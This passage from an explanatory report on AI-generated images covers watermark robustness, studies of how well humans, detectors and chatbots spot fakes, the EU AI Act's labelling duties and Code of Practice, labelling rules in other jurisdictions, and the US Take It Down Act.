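
All of this assumes that the generator adds a mark. A company can ensure this for a model it hosts, but with an open-weight model the marking program usually runs as a separate step after generation, which the user can skip.

Developers have tried building the mark into the model itself. Stable Signature, from 2023, adjusts the last part of a diffusion model so that every picture it produces carries a code, which leaves no separate watermarking step to skip. But anyone who has the model's files can train it further, and *Stable Signature Is Unstable*, a 2024 paper by Neil Gong and colleagues, showed that this can remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues also consider removal particularly easy when attackers have the watermarking system's files.

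Neither a better watermark nor a law requiring companies to mark their output can close this gap, because people who want to deceive can run an older model or an altered copy that adds no watermark. The pictures they get are currently about a year behind in quality. This also limits the practical value of the attacks on SynthID, because a forger who accepts the lower quality has no mark to remove.

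The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is genuine. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-made, and that half the AI-made pictures in circulation still carry a readable mark. If the checker finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made drops only from 50% to 33%. In the Time opinion piece *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) worries that such tools give people false confidence in what passes as genuine. A checker that answered "no mark found, which says little about whether this is real" would reduce that risk, though many users would probably still take the answer to mean that the picture is real.

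## Tests of whether people and software can spot AI images

When a picture has no watermark or signed record, viewers must judge it by how it looks, by statistical traces in its pixels, or by facts outside the picture, such as who took it and where.

### How well people do

Microsoft ran an online quiz called "Real or Not" and published the results in 2025. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of real and AI-made pictures and got 62% right, where guessing would get about half. They did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on images, video, sound and text and found lower accuracy, about 56% overall and 53% for images. The margins of error for both figures included 50%.

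Most earlier experiments with faces used old generators, particularly StyleGAN2 from 2020. *Is this real?* summarises studies of still faces in which some groups did no better than chance and others got 60% to 65% right, and people tended to overrate their own ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people still often do no better than chance, but results with newer generators vary much more than that suggests.

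Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, divided 524 people into five groups of about 100, one for each generator, and showed them photographs of faces mixed with fakes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits from July 2025. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used 120 deliberately difficult pictures.

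| Study | Source of the fakes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Midjourney, difficult cases only | 54% |
| Guo and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 57% |
| Guo and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 78% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Guo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 89% |

Images from the newer generators were easier to spot than those from StyleGAN2. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the overly polished look of newer AI portraits, which people notice without training, while StyleGAN2 makes small mistakes in places where few people look.

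The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 89%. Guo and colleagues used whatever the generators produced, while Pavão picked the fakes carefully, as a hoaxer would. If only one AI picture in ten would fool most viewers, someone who makes 20 still has an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of getting at least one that does. The low figure is therefore a better guide to how well people spot deliberate fakes, and the higher ones to how well they spot the ordinary AI pictures in a feed. The fakes all came from generators of 2025 or earlier, so people may do worse on pictures from the models of late 2026.

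Among people who took Kim and Kim's test on a phone, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

Training helps mostly when it covers the generator that made the images. Guo and colleagues gave some participants a short video and practice questions about the one generator they would be tested on, and accuracy on the ChatGPT faces rose from 82% to 94%. General training on all five generators left accuracy at about 75% and lowered it on Stable Diffusion faces from 88% to 81%. People who came back five months later had kept their gains, but outside an experiment nobody knows in advance which generator made a picture. Broader training can still work for professionals. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 analysts working for the US government judged a varied set of images better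 after a 30-minute lesson.

### What detectors look for

A detector is usually a neural network that developers train on many real and AI-made pictures to score new ones. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the traces that such software uses.

Some traces come from the way generators enlarge a small code into a full picture. Suppose a program enlarges a row of pixels with brightness 10, 20 and 30 by filling the gaps with averages, which gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Every second pixel is then exactly halfway in brightness between its neighbours. This would almost never happen along a whole row in a photograph, because a camera's sensor adds random noise. Real generators use more complicated methods, but these can still leave faint repeating patterns in the fine detail. Deng and colleagues report that AI images usually have more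 energy than photographs in the middle and high frequencies, which represent fine detail.

Other traces are errors in light or geometry. In a sunlit scene, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points of their shadows should meet at the sun's position in the picture, or at the point directly opposite if the sun is behind the camera. An analyst can check this with a ruler, even on a compressed image. The check needs clear shadows, and it would not catch an AI image whose shadows are correct.

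Many recent detectors start from a large vision model that was not built for forensics, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Developers feed the model's numerical description of a picture into a small program that learns to separate real pictures from fake ones. These detectors often handle unfamiliar generators better than other detectors do, but a description made for matching captions mostly records what the picture shows.

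### Why they fail on new generators and compressed copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* that a detector can learn the wrong differences between real and AI images. They trained an ordinary detector on real cats and AI-made dogs, then tested it on real dogs and AI-made cats. Its performance dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. No serious training set is that lopsided, but some contain subtler coincidences. Researchers found that scores on GenImage, a popular test collection, partly reflected differences in compression and resolution between its real and fake pictures.

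Even a detector that has learned real traces of generation learned them from the generators in its training data. A new generator may enlarge its images differently and so not leave the same traces.

JPEG compression also removes traces of AI editing, because it saves space mainly by rounding off the fine detail that many detectors use. Shrinking a picture damages the same detail by merging neighbouring pixels. Researchers usually measure the loss with AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine picture. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their own company BitMind's detector on face swaps. Its AUC was 0.936 on the original files, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after they shrank the pictures to 128 pixels. An older detector called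 SBI fell from 0.857 to 0.361 on the shrunken copies, which is worse than guessing.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Most test collections consist of fakes that researchers made themselves. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead gathered material that had circulated in 2024. Most of the team worked at TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit with a free detection service. Journalists and fact-checkers began sending it suspicious items in April 2024, and the public could do so from September. The team added posts from X that Community Notes had flagged. The collection includes video and audio as well as still images. The team kept only still images with photorealistic faces, which left 1,208 fakes and 767 real pictures.

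Seven people labelled the material. They searched for the original source and for articles by professional fact-checkers. If neither settled the matter, they could label a picture fake if it had at least three typical signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. They discarded anything they could not classify. This would have removed any flawless fake with no traceable source, which makes the set easier than real life. But users often submitted a picture because it had puzzled them, which makes the set harder.

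The three open-source image detectors did little better than guessing:

| Detector | AUC on earlier test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

UFD caught nearly every fake only because it called almost every picture fake, including 99% of the real ones. The team then trained the detectors further on part of the new collection. This barely improved the image detectors, perhaps because the collection had too few pictures.

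Commercial tools did much better. The one with the highest AUC, 0.90, judged 82% of the pictures correctly, and another with a slightly lower AUC judged 86% correctly. Chandra and colleagues conclude that these tools still fall short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or better. However, that figure comes not from a test of analysts but from a check in which the team's leader relabelled a sample of the images and disagreed with the first label 9% of the time. Both labels could be wrong even when they matched, and the labellers could search the web, while the software had only the file. The figure is still a plausible estimate of what a trained person can do with time and a search engine, but it doesn't measure how well the same person would do by eye.

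Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found a similar pattern in 232 political images that had spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.75. One detector from a US defence research programme labelled 99% of the fakes as genuine. Reality Defender, a commercial tool, judged 94% of the images correctly, but 200 of the 232 were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 86%.

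### Two detectors from 2026

Zhang and colleagues designed their own detector to avoid the mistake with the cats and dogs. Whole-picture methods average the evidence, so a flaw confined to two of 49 regions counts for only about 4% of the result. The new detector cuts the picture into 49 squares and has a vision model describe each one. A small network then turns each description into a "forensic signature", which its training pushes to bring out traces of generation and play down the subject. Finally, the software compares the picture $y$ with $R$ genuine reference pictures $x_1,\dots,x_R$:

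$$S(y)=A+1-\frac{2}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}k(x_r,y)$$

$k$ measures how similar two pictures' signatures are, from 0 to 1, and $A$ is the average similarity among the reference pictures. If $A$ is 0.8, a picture that is 0.8 similar to the references scores 0.2, and one that is 0.5 similar scores 0.8. The software labels a picture fake when its score passes a threshold.

On pictures from nine generators, the detector reached an average AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.901 for a version that averaged over the whole picture. This is good evidence that looking at small regions helps. JPEG compression lowered the detector's AUC by about 4 points, and blur and added noise lowered it by about 14 each. The results are weak evidence of how well it would work on fakes in circulation, because UFD, DistilDIRE and NPR scored equally high on their own test sets before they were tested on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Zhang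 and colleagues did test on WildRF, a collection from social media, but it is evidently much easier than Deepfake-Eval-2024, since BitMind's detector scored at least 0.997 on WildRF and only 0.915 on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

BitMind tries to solve the problem by constantly retraining its detectors. It draws on an open competition that pays some participants for pictures that fool the current detectors and others for detectors that catch them. The version of April 2026 judged 85.8% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images correctly, about level with the best commercial tool of December 2024. But it came out more than a year after those images were collected, and it may do worse on fakes from this year's generators. Miyachi and Uys also tested successive versions on pictures from generators that the oldest version, from November, had not been trained on. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902, which supports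 their case for frequent updates. They are testing their own product, but they also report that it caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when the threshold was set to flag just 1% of genuine items.

### How often an alarm is right

As with viewers' own suspicions, how far to trust a detector's alarm depends on how many of the pictures are fake to begin with. Suppose a social network runs a detector that catches 90% of fakes and has a false positive rate of 5%, and that 1% of uploads are fake. Of 10,000 pictures, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if $p$ is the share of fakes, $c$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate, then

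$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}.$$

A newsroom checks only pictures that somebody already doubts. If half of 1,000 such pictures are fake, the same detector flags 450 of the 500 fakes and 25 of the 500 genuine pictures, so 95% of the pictures it flags are fake. But about one in ten of the pictures it doesn't flag is fake, compared with one in a thousand on the social network.

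The two leading commercial tools in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are an example of how this affects the choice of a detector. Their false positive rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Alarms right if 1% are fake | Alarms right if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 15% | 95% |
| Tool with 82% accuracy | 71% | about 1% | about 39% | 98% |
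| Tool with 86% accuracy | 79% | about 4% | about 17% | 95% |

The less accurate tool is better for a social network because it raises fewer false alarms. Even so, a network that used it to label pictures automatically would mislabel more genuine photographs than it caught fakes. A newsroom might prefer the more accurate tool, which misses fewer fakes, because an editor can check every alarm.

### Asking a chatbot

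Many people now ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated. Some chatbots can check for a watermark such as SynthID, but otherwise they judge the image much as a person would, or search the web for it.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested several chatbots on their political images. GPT-5 classified 18% of the fakes as genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.5%. The published rates imply that GPT-5 and Claude each wrongly flagged at most one of about 32 genuine images, while Gemini got roughly 13 wrong, although some of those may have been unusable answers. Fact-checkers had already written about these images, and Lin and colleagues note that the paid chatbots can retrieve information from the web, so they may have found some of the answers online.

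*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by using portraits of unknown people. It tested 19 models on 198 of the pictures from Kim and Kim's experiment, and they scored between 58% and 93%. People in their twenties had averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 66%. In June the best models only matched young adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, beat them with 92.8%, missing 17 of 132 fakes and mistaking one of 66 photographs for a fake.

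Most of the other models were strongly biased toward calling pictures either AI-made or real, and a user would not know about the bias. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 15 of the 66 photographs AI-made. At that rate, if 1% of pictures were fake, only about 4% of those it called AI-made would actually be fake. Claude Opus 4.8 called 45 of the 66 photographs AI-made, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called almost everything real. People mistook fakes for photographs about as often as they mistook photographs for fakes.

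The models' answers were also inconsistent. Each model first saw four labelled examples, and when the researchers repeated the test with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. Some of this was random, since GPT-5.5 changed 9% of its answers when it got an identical request twice. The models' explanations matched their verdicts more than the truth, so a fluent explanation about skin texture does not show that a verdict is correct. The portraits were about a year old when the models judged them. GPT-5.6 Sol's result strongly supports the claim that chatbots can be good detectors, but a single answer from an unspecified chatbot is still poor evidence about a particular photograph.

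### How investigators verify a picture

Professional fact-checkers put most of their effort into evidence outside the image itself, which better generators cannot remove. They usually start with a reverse image search for earlier copies. An older copy reveals that a photograph has been recycled, and an unaltered copy reveals an edit, as with the White House picture of the weeping protester.

The TrueMedia.org team described its labelling procedure. If a search led to a little-known site that credited a news agency, the labeller checked the agency's own site for the picture. If it led to social media, the labeller looked for clues in the comments and judged the account's credibility. For a picture of a public event, they searched for reports that the event had happened. They also asked ChatGPT to suggest sources, but did not treat its answer as proof. When a search produced no match and they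 had no other clue, they recorded "unknown". This is often the right answer, since a new photograph from a witness has no earlier copies either.

Investigators then check whether the place and time fit the claim. They compare buildings, road markings and hills with satellite pictures and street-level photographs, and the weather with local records. Shadows can help them check the time. An upright post of height $h$ on level ground casts a shadow of length $L=h/\tan\theta$, where $\theta$ is the sun's angle above the horizon. In London the sun never rises above about 15° at the winter solstice, so a two-metre post casts a shadow of at least 7.4 metres. If a picture supposedly taken there that day shows the post with a two-metre shadow, the date or the place is wrong, or the scene never existed.

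These checks can show that a street is real, but not that the event happened there. If someone uses AI to add a body or a burning car to a real photograph, the buildings and shadows are still right. To catch that, an investigator needs the original file or other people's pictures of the same moment, and preferably a conversation with the photographer. If several witnesses who don't know each other photographed the same car from different angles, a forger would have had to fake all their pictures consistently. If only one person was there, the investigator may have only that person's word and whatever the file contains.

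## The European Union's duty to label AI images

Tracing a picture's origin can take an investigator hours, and sometimes the origin remains unknown. The European Union's AI Act tries to reduce this work by making those who use AI to create images disclose it from the start. Article 50 of the Act puts one duty on the companies behind image generators and another on professional users who make deepfakes with them.

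### Marks for software and labels for people

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name. Providers must mark the images their systems make or alter so that software can recognise them as AI output. They don't have to mark images when the system only helps with ordinary editing or leaves the picture substantially the same.

Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, must disclose the deepfakes they make. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools or extra steps. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark, and a notice in a menu or the terms of use is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle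 what the AI Act means.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), this date was a late compromise between the Commission and the member states, which had wanted to give companies until February 2027, and the European Parliament, which had wanted 2 November. The extra time did not apply to labelling deepfakes. Pictures made before 2 August need neither a mark nor a label. The amending law that set the December date also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

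The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so an advertising agency with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises generators whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities handle most other cases, including most deployers. The notice adds that effective enforcement depends on governments giving these authorities enough resources.

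Article 50 leaves two large gaps. First, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it, although the generator's provider must still mark it. Second, the publisher of an open-weight model has no duty to mark images if it publishes the model on its own, because the European Commission treats such a model as a component. Article 50 still covers a complete image generator with an open licence, and a company that builds an app on an open-weight model must mark the app's images. But someone who runs the model at home may get unmarked images, and does not have to label them unless acting professionally.

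### What the Act counts as a deepfake

A picture, video or recording made or altered with AI is a deepfake under the Act if it resembles an existing person, animal, thing, place or event and people would wrongly take it to be genuine or true. The deployer need not have meant to deceive anyone.

The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include people and things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it could not mislead anyone. This reading goes beyond the usual meaning of the word, and a court might find that it stretches the text. But it suits the Act's purpose, because a fake picture of an invented eyewitness can mislead people as much as one of a real person.

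An altered photograph counts as a deepfake if the edit changes what viewers would conclude from it. Correcting the colours or removing a passer-by usually does not. The European Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial background changes may affect whether people can trust a picture. In advertising, showing a real car in front of an AI-made landscape is normally acceptable, but an AI picture that makes the car look better than it is counts as a deepfake.

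A lighter rule covers deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The word "evidently" narrows this rule considerably, because viewers must be able to tell what kind of work they are looking at. If a picture is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies.

### The Code of Practice

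Article 50 does not specify which marks to use. Six independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that does, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Under the code, providers should generally apply two layers of marking to images.

The first layer is digitally signed metadata stating that AI made or altered the picture, with a timestamp if the system can supply one. IPTC (2026) notes that only the C2PA standard, which underlies Content Credentials, meets the Code's description, although the Code does not name a technology. The second layer is an invisible watermark, which serves as a backup if the metadata is lost. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of what they generate.

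Signatories also agree to keep existing marks, as far as technically feasible, when a user uploads a marked picture for editing. Their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing the marks. They must also offer a way to check for their own marks, normally for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its checker is expensive to run, but may never charge the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers or regulators.

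A fact-checker with an unfamiliar picture still has to try one company's checker after another. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example by connecting their checkers through a common interface, running a shared checker, or putting a readable signpost in the picture that shows which checker to use. If this works, it will probably help the public more than any other part of the Code.

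The Code sets rules for deployers on how labels should look and where they should go. A label must be visible at first sight and, in most cases, be part of the picture. The EU has designed three icons that deployers may use: one for fully AI-made content, one for content modified with AI, and a basic one that links to further information. In user tests in several countries, people noticed and understood the versions with a word such as "modified" much better than those without.

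By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight Flux models. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, Alibaba and ByteDance are not on the list. The deployers include Lufthansa, the photo agency Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania, many advertising agencies and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but apparently no political party.

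A company that has not signed the code must still obey Article 50 and show by other means that it complies. The European Commission warns that such a company will probably face more requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance, because such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

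### What the drafts dropped and what critics doubt

The Code went through two earlier drafts, and the drafters weakened several demands after consultation. The first draft would have made deployers sort content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final version drops this requirement, although deployers can still show the distinction through their choice of icon. The second draft required a watermark that anyone could read, which would have made checking much easier but might also have shown forgers what to remove or copy. In the final version, such a watermark is one of several options for making checkers work together.

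The Act calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but IPTC points out that no existing technique meets all four criteria. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) also reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

Before the Code existed, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) rated invisible marks as "fair" and visible labels as poor in *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation. They rated visible labels as poor because these depend on the viewer's attention and people with bad intentions can leave them off. They also argued that a label may do nothing about harm that has already happened. The Code's second layer of marking partly addresses the concern about lost metadata, but the Code does not stop dishonest deployers from leaving off labels.

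### One campaign picture under the rules

Suppose a party in an EU country wants to attack a rival a week before an election. A staff member asks a hosted generator for a realistic picture of the rival drinking champagne with a property developer at a meeting that never happened. The party posts the picture on Instagram.

The generator's provider must make sure the file carries a machine-readable mark. This duty applies whatever the picture shows, so the provider does not have to recognise the politician. If the provider follows the Code, the file will contain signed metadata and a watermark.

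The party is the deployer, because it decided whether and how to use the generator. The staff member is not a separate deployer. The picture is clearly a deepfake under the Act, so the party must label it visibly by the time anyone first sees it. If the party had hired an agency and left all decisions about AI to it, the agency would be the deployer. A deepfake that flattered the party's own candidate would also need a label.

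Instagram has no duty under Article 50 to label the picture or check it, because it only distributes what others have made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but audits have found that many still strip the marks. The Digital Services Act suggests that very large platforms prominently mark deceptive pictures as one way to reduce risks. This suggestion also covers cheapfakes, which Article 50 does not.

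A supporter who shares the picture has no duty to label it. A supporter who made the same picture at home would also have no duty, unless campaigning was their job or they regularly earned money from such posts. A party that wants an unlabelled fake in circulation could therefore wait for enthusiasts to make one. If the party asked them to, they would arguably be acting under its authority and the duty would fall on the party, but a regulator would have to prove that the party had asked.

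The lighter rule for satire would probably apply if the picture showed the rival in a bathtub of champagne, with a caption mocking a tax cut for developers. A small notice in a corner might then be enough. But a believable snapshot looks like news, and the party could not make it satire by later claiming it was a joke.

A proper label does not make the picture lawful. The rival could still sue under national law on defamation or on the use of a person's image, and data protection law applies because the picture shows an identifiable person. An authority would be very unlikely to impose a fine in the week before the vote.

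### China, California and India

Other jurisdictions divide the work differently, and the biggest difference is whether platforms must check what people upload.

| Place | In force | Makers of generators | People who post | Must platforms check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | August 2026 | machine-readable mark | professionals label deepfakes | not under Article 50 |
| China | September 2025 | visible label and hidden metadata | everyone declares AI content | yes |
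| California | August 2026; platforms from January 2027 | hidden mark, optional visible label, free checker | no duty | only for standard provenance data |
| India | February 2026 | visible label and permanent metadata | users of large platforms declare AI content | yes |

China's rules give platforms the most precise instructions. A platform must check each file for the hidden metadata. If it finds the metadata, it labels the post as AI-made. If the metadata is missing but the user has declared the content as AI-made, it labels the post as possibly AI-made. If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of generation, it labels the post as suspected to be AI-made. These grades let a platform act on weak evidence without presenting it as certain. A user can ask a generator's provider for a copy without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the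 provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 and for camera makers from 1 January 2028. Platforms will have to check for provenance data in a standard format, tell users when it is present, and avoid knowingly removing it, but they will not have to judge images that lack it.

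India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least a tenth of a picture, but the government replaced this with a general requirement that labels be prominent.

In China or India, platforms would have to check the champagne picture for signs of AI, whatever the party claimed. In the EU, voters would see a label only if the party disclosed its use of AI or the platform chose to add one. However, compulsory checks will lead platforms to wrongly flag many genuine photographs, because they must rely on detectors for unmarked pictures. California's rule avoids most of these errors but misses any fake that has lost its metadata.

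### What labels do to viewers

All these laws are based on the assumption that a label changes how people treat a picture. Experiments suggest that it does, though modestly and not always in the intended way.

In two survey experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels explaining how a post's content was made, such as that AI generated it, with labels warning that the content may mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claims, but labels that only mentioned AI made little difference to how likely people said they were to engage with the post. The EU's icons only mention AI, so they may somewhat reduce belief in fakes without doing much to slow their spread.

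The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. In a 2023 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, more than 5,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China judged which terms fitted which content. They associated "AI generated" with how the content was produced, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with deception. If a law requires the same "AI" label on an advertisement and on a smear against a politician, the label therefore gives viewers little help in deciding which one to worry about.

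Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2024 with news headlines and 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers found headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers mostly assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. The size of the effect may be different for photographs, but people would probably misunderstand the label there too, since someone who sees an AI label on a news photograph cannot know whether AI invented the scene or only extended the sky.

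Labelling content as AI-made does not necessarily cancel its effect. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some of them that AI was the author. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the participants who were told who the author was believed it. This is not very worrying, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a fake photograph is persuasive only as a record of something that happened. A viewer who believes the label on a fake photograph should therefore discount the image completely.

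In three experiments published in 2026, with 673 people in total, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake video of a person confessing to a crime or another wrong. Some participants were warned that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who said they had believed the warning. A voter who sees a labelled smear is in a similar position. Still pictures probably have a weaker effect, since a video with a voice and a face is more vivid, and edited videos distorted memories more than edited stills did in the MIT experiment. But a labelled still may also influence viewers.

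### Whether labels make unlabelled fakes look genuine

If some AI pictures carry labels, people may assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect for text in 2020. In an experiment with 5,271 people, those who saw warnings on some false headlines judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

The evidence for images is mixed. In 2025, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran a survey experiment in which more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU judged claims illustrated with either AI-made or human-made pictures. As intended, labels on AI pictures made false claims less credible. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. AI labels could therefore help people who spread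 cheapfakes, which never need one. In the experiments on labelled AI images described earlier, by contrast, the added trust in unlabelled pictures roughly offset the added suspicion that the labels caused.

People are partly right to trust unlabelled pictures more, because labelling makes those pictures less likely to be AI-made. But it may not make them less likely to be deceptive. Suppose a feed contains 800 genuine pictures, 180 harmless AI images and 20 AI fakes meant to deceive. If 70% of the harmless AI images carry a label, but only 10% of the fakes do because their makers avoid it, 872 pictures remain unlabelled, of which 72 are AI-made. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls from 20% to about 8%. But 18 of the 872 are fakes meant to deceive, which is 2.1%, compared with 2% before labelling.

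In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, so that readers no longer took a missing tag to mean that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The nearest equivalent for pictures would be to show a camera's Content Credentials on genuine photographs alongside labels on AI ones, but few photographs reach viewers with these credentials. Until more do, a platform could at least tell users that it has not checked unlabelled pictures.

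## The Take It Down Act and other rules on removal and banned tools

AI labels do little for the person shown in a sexual deepfake, so lawmakers have written stricter rules for these pictures. The United States requires platforms to remove them on request, Britain wants services to stop copies from reappearing, and the European Union has banned tools that make them.

### The crime and the duty to remove

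President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. One part, which took effect that day, made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent. The legal analysis *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the offence as "knowingly publishing" an authentic or synthetic image. An AI-made picture counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, so an obvious cartoon does not. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish. It does not punish making a picture and keeping it, which British law does.

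The other part has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. When a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the picture and any known identical copies within 48 hours. This duty covers websites, apps and online services on which users post their own material, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC's notice *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists messaging apps among the services covered. Email and internet access providers are exempt.

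### One request, step by step

Suppose someone runs a university student's holiday photo through a "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photos into nude ones, and posts the result on a social network. A friend tells the student on Monday, and at nine that evening she asks the network to remove the picture.

Playboy's page for such requests, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists four things she must provide: a signature, enough information to find the picture (such as its web address), a short good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and her contact details. She may not need an account, since the FTC has urged platforms to accept requests from people without one, according to the National Law Review. The network then has until nine on Wednesday evening to take the picture down.

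If the network misses the deadline, she can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. The network then risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not let her sue the network for missing the deadline, although state laws on such images still apply.

The removal process can fail a victim in several ways. She has to learn that the picture exists, and if she has only heard about it, she may not be able to say where it is. She must also send a separate request to each platform where it appears. The duty to remove "identical" copies may not cover a cropped or mirrored one, and it does not cover a second fake made from the same photograph.

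Even if the platform removes the picture on time, most of the people who would have seen it in their feeds will have seen it by Wednesday evening. Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a typical post on Twitter, now X, received half of its views within about 80 minutes. Removal still matters a good deal because it stops later viewers, such as an employer who searches for her name, from finding the picture there.

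### Enforcement since May 2026

On 11 May, the FTC's chairman sent letters to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Discord, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. According to the FTC (2026), the complaint site opened on 19 May, the day enforcement began.

JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reported that the agency also warned 12 "nudify" websites that month. The FTC told them by letter that they appeared to have no process for removal requests and should comply immediately, but that this was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. The Act is poorly suited to such sites because, although it can punish a site that hosts pictures and ignores removal requests, a site that added a request form and answered every request on time could go on making new pictures.

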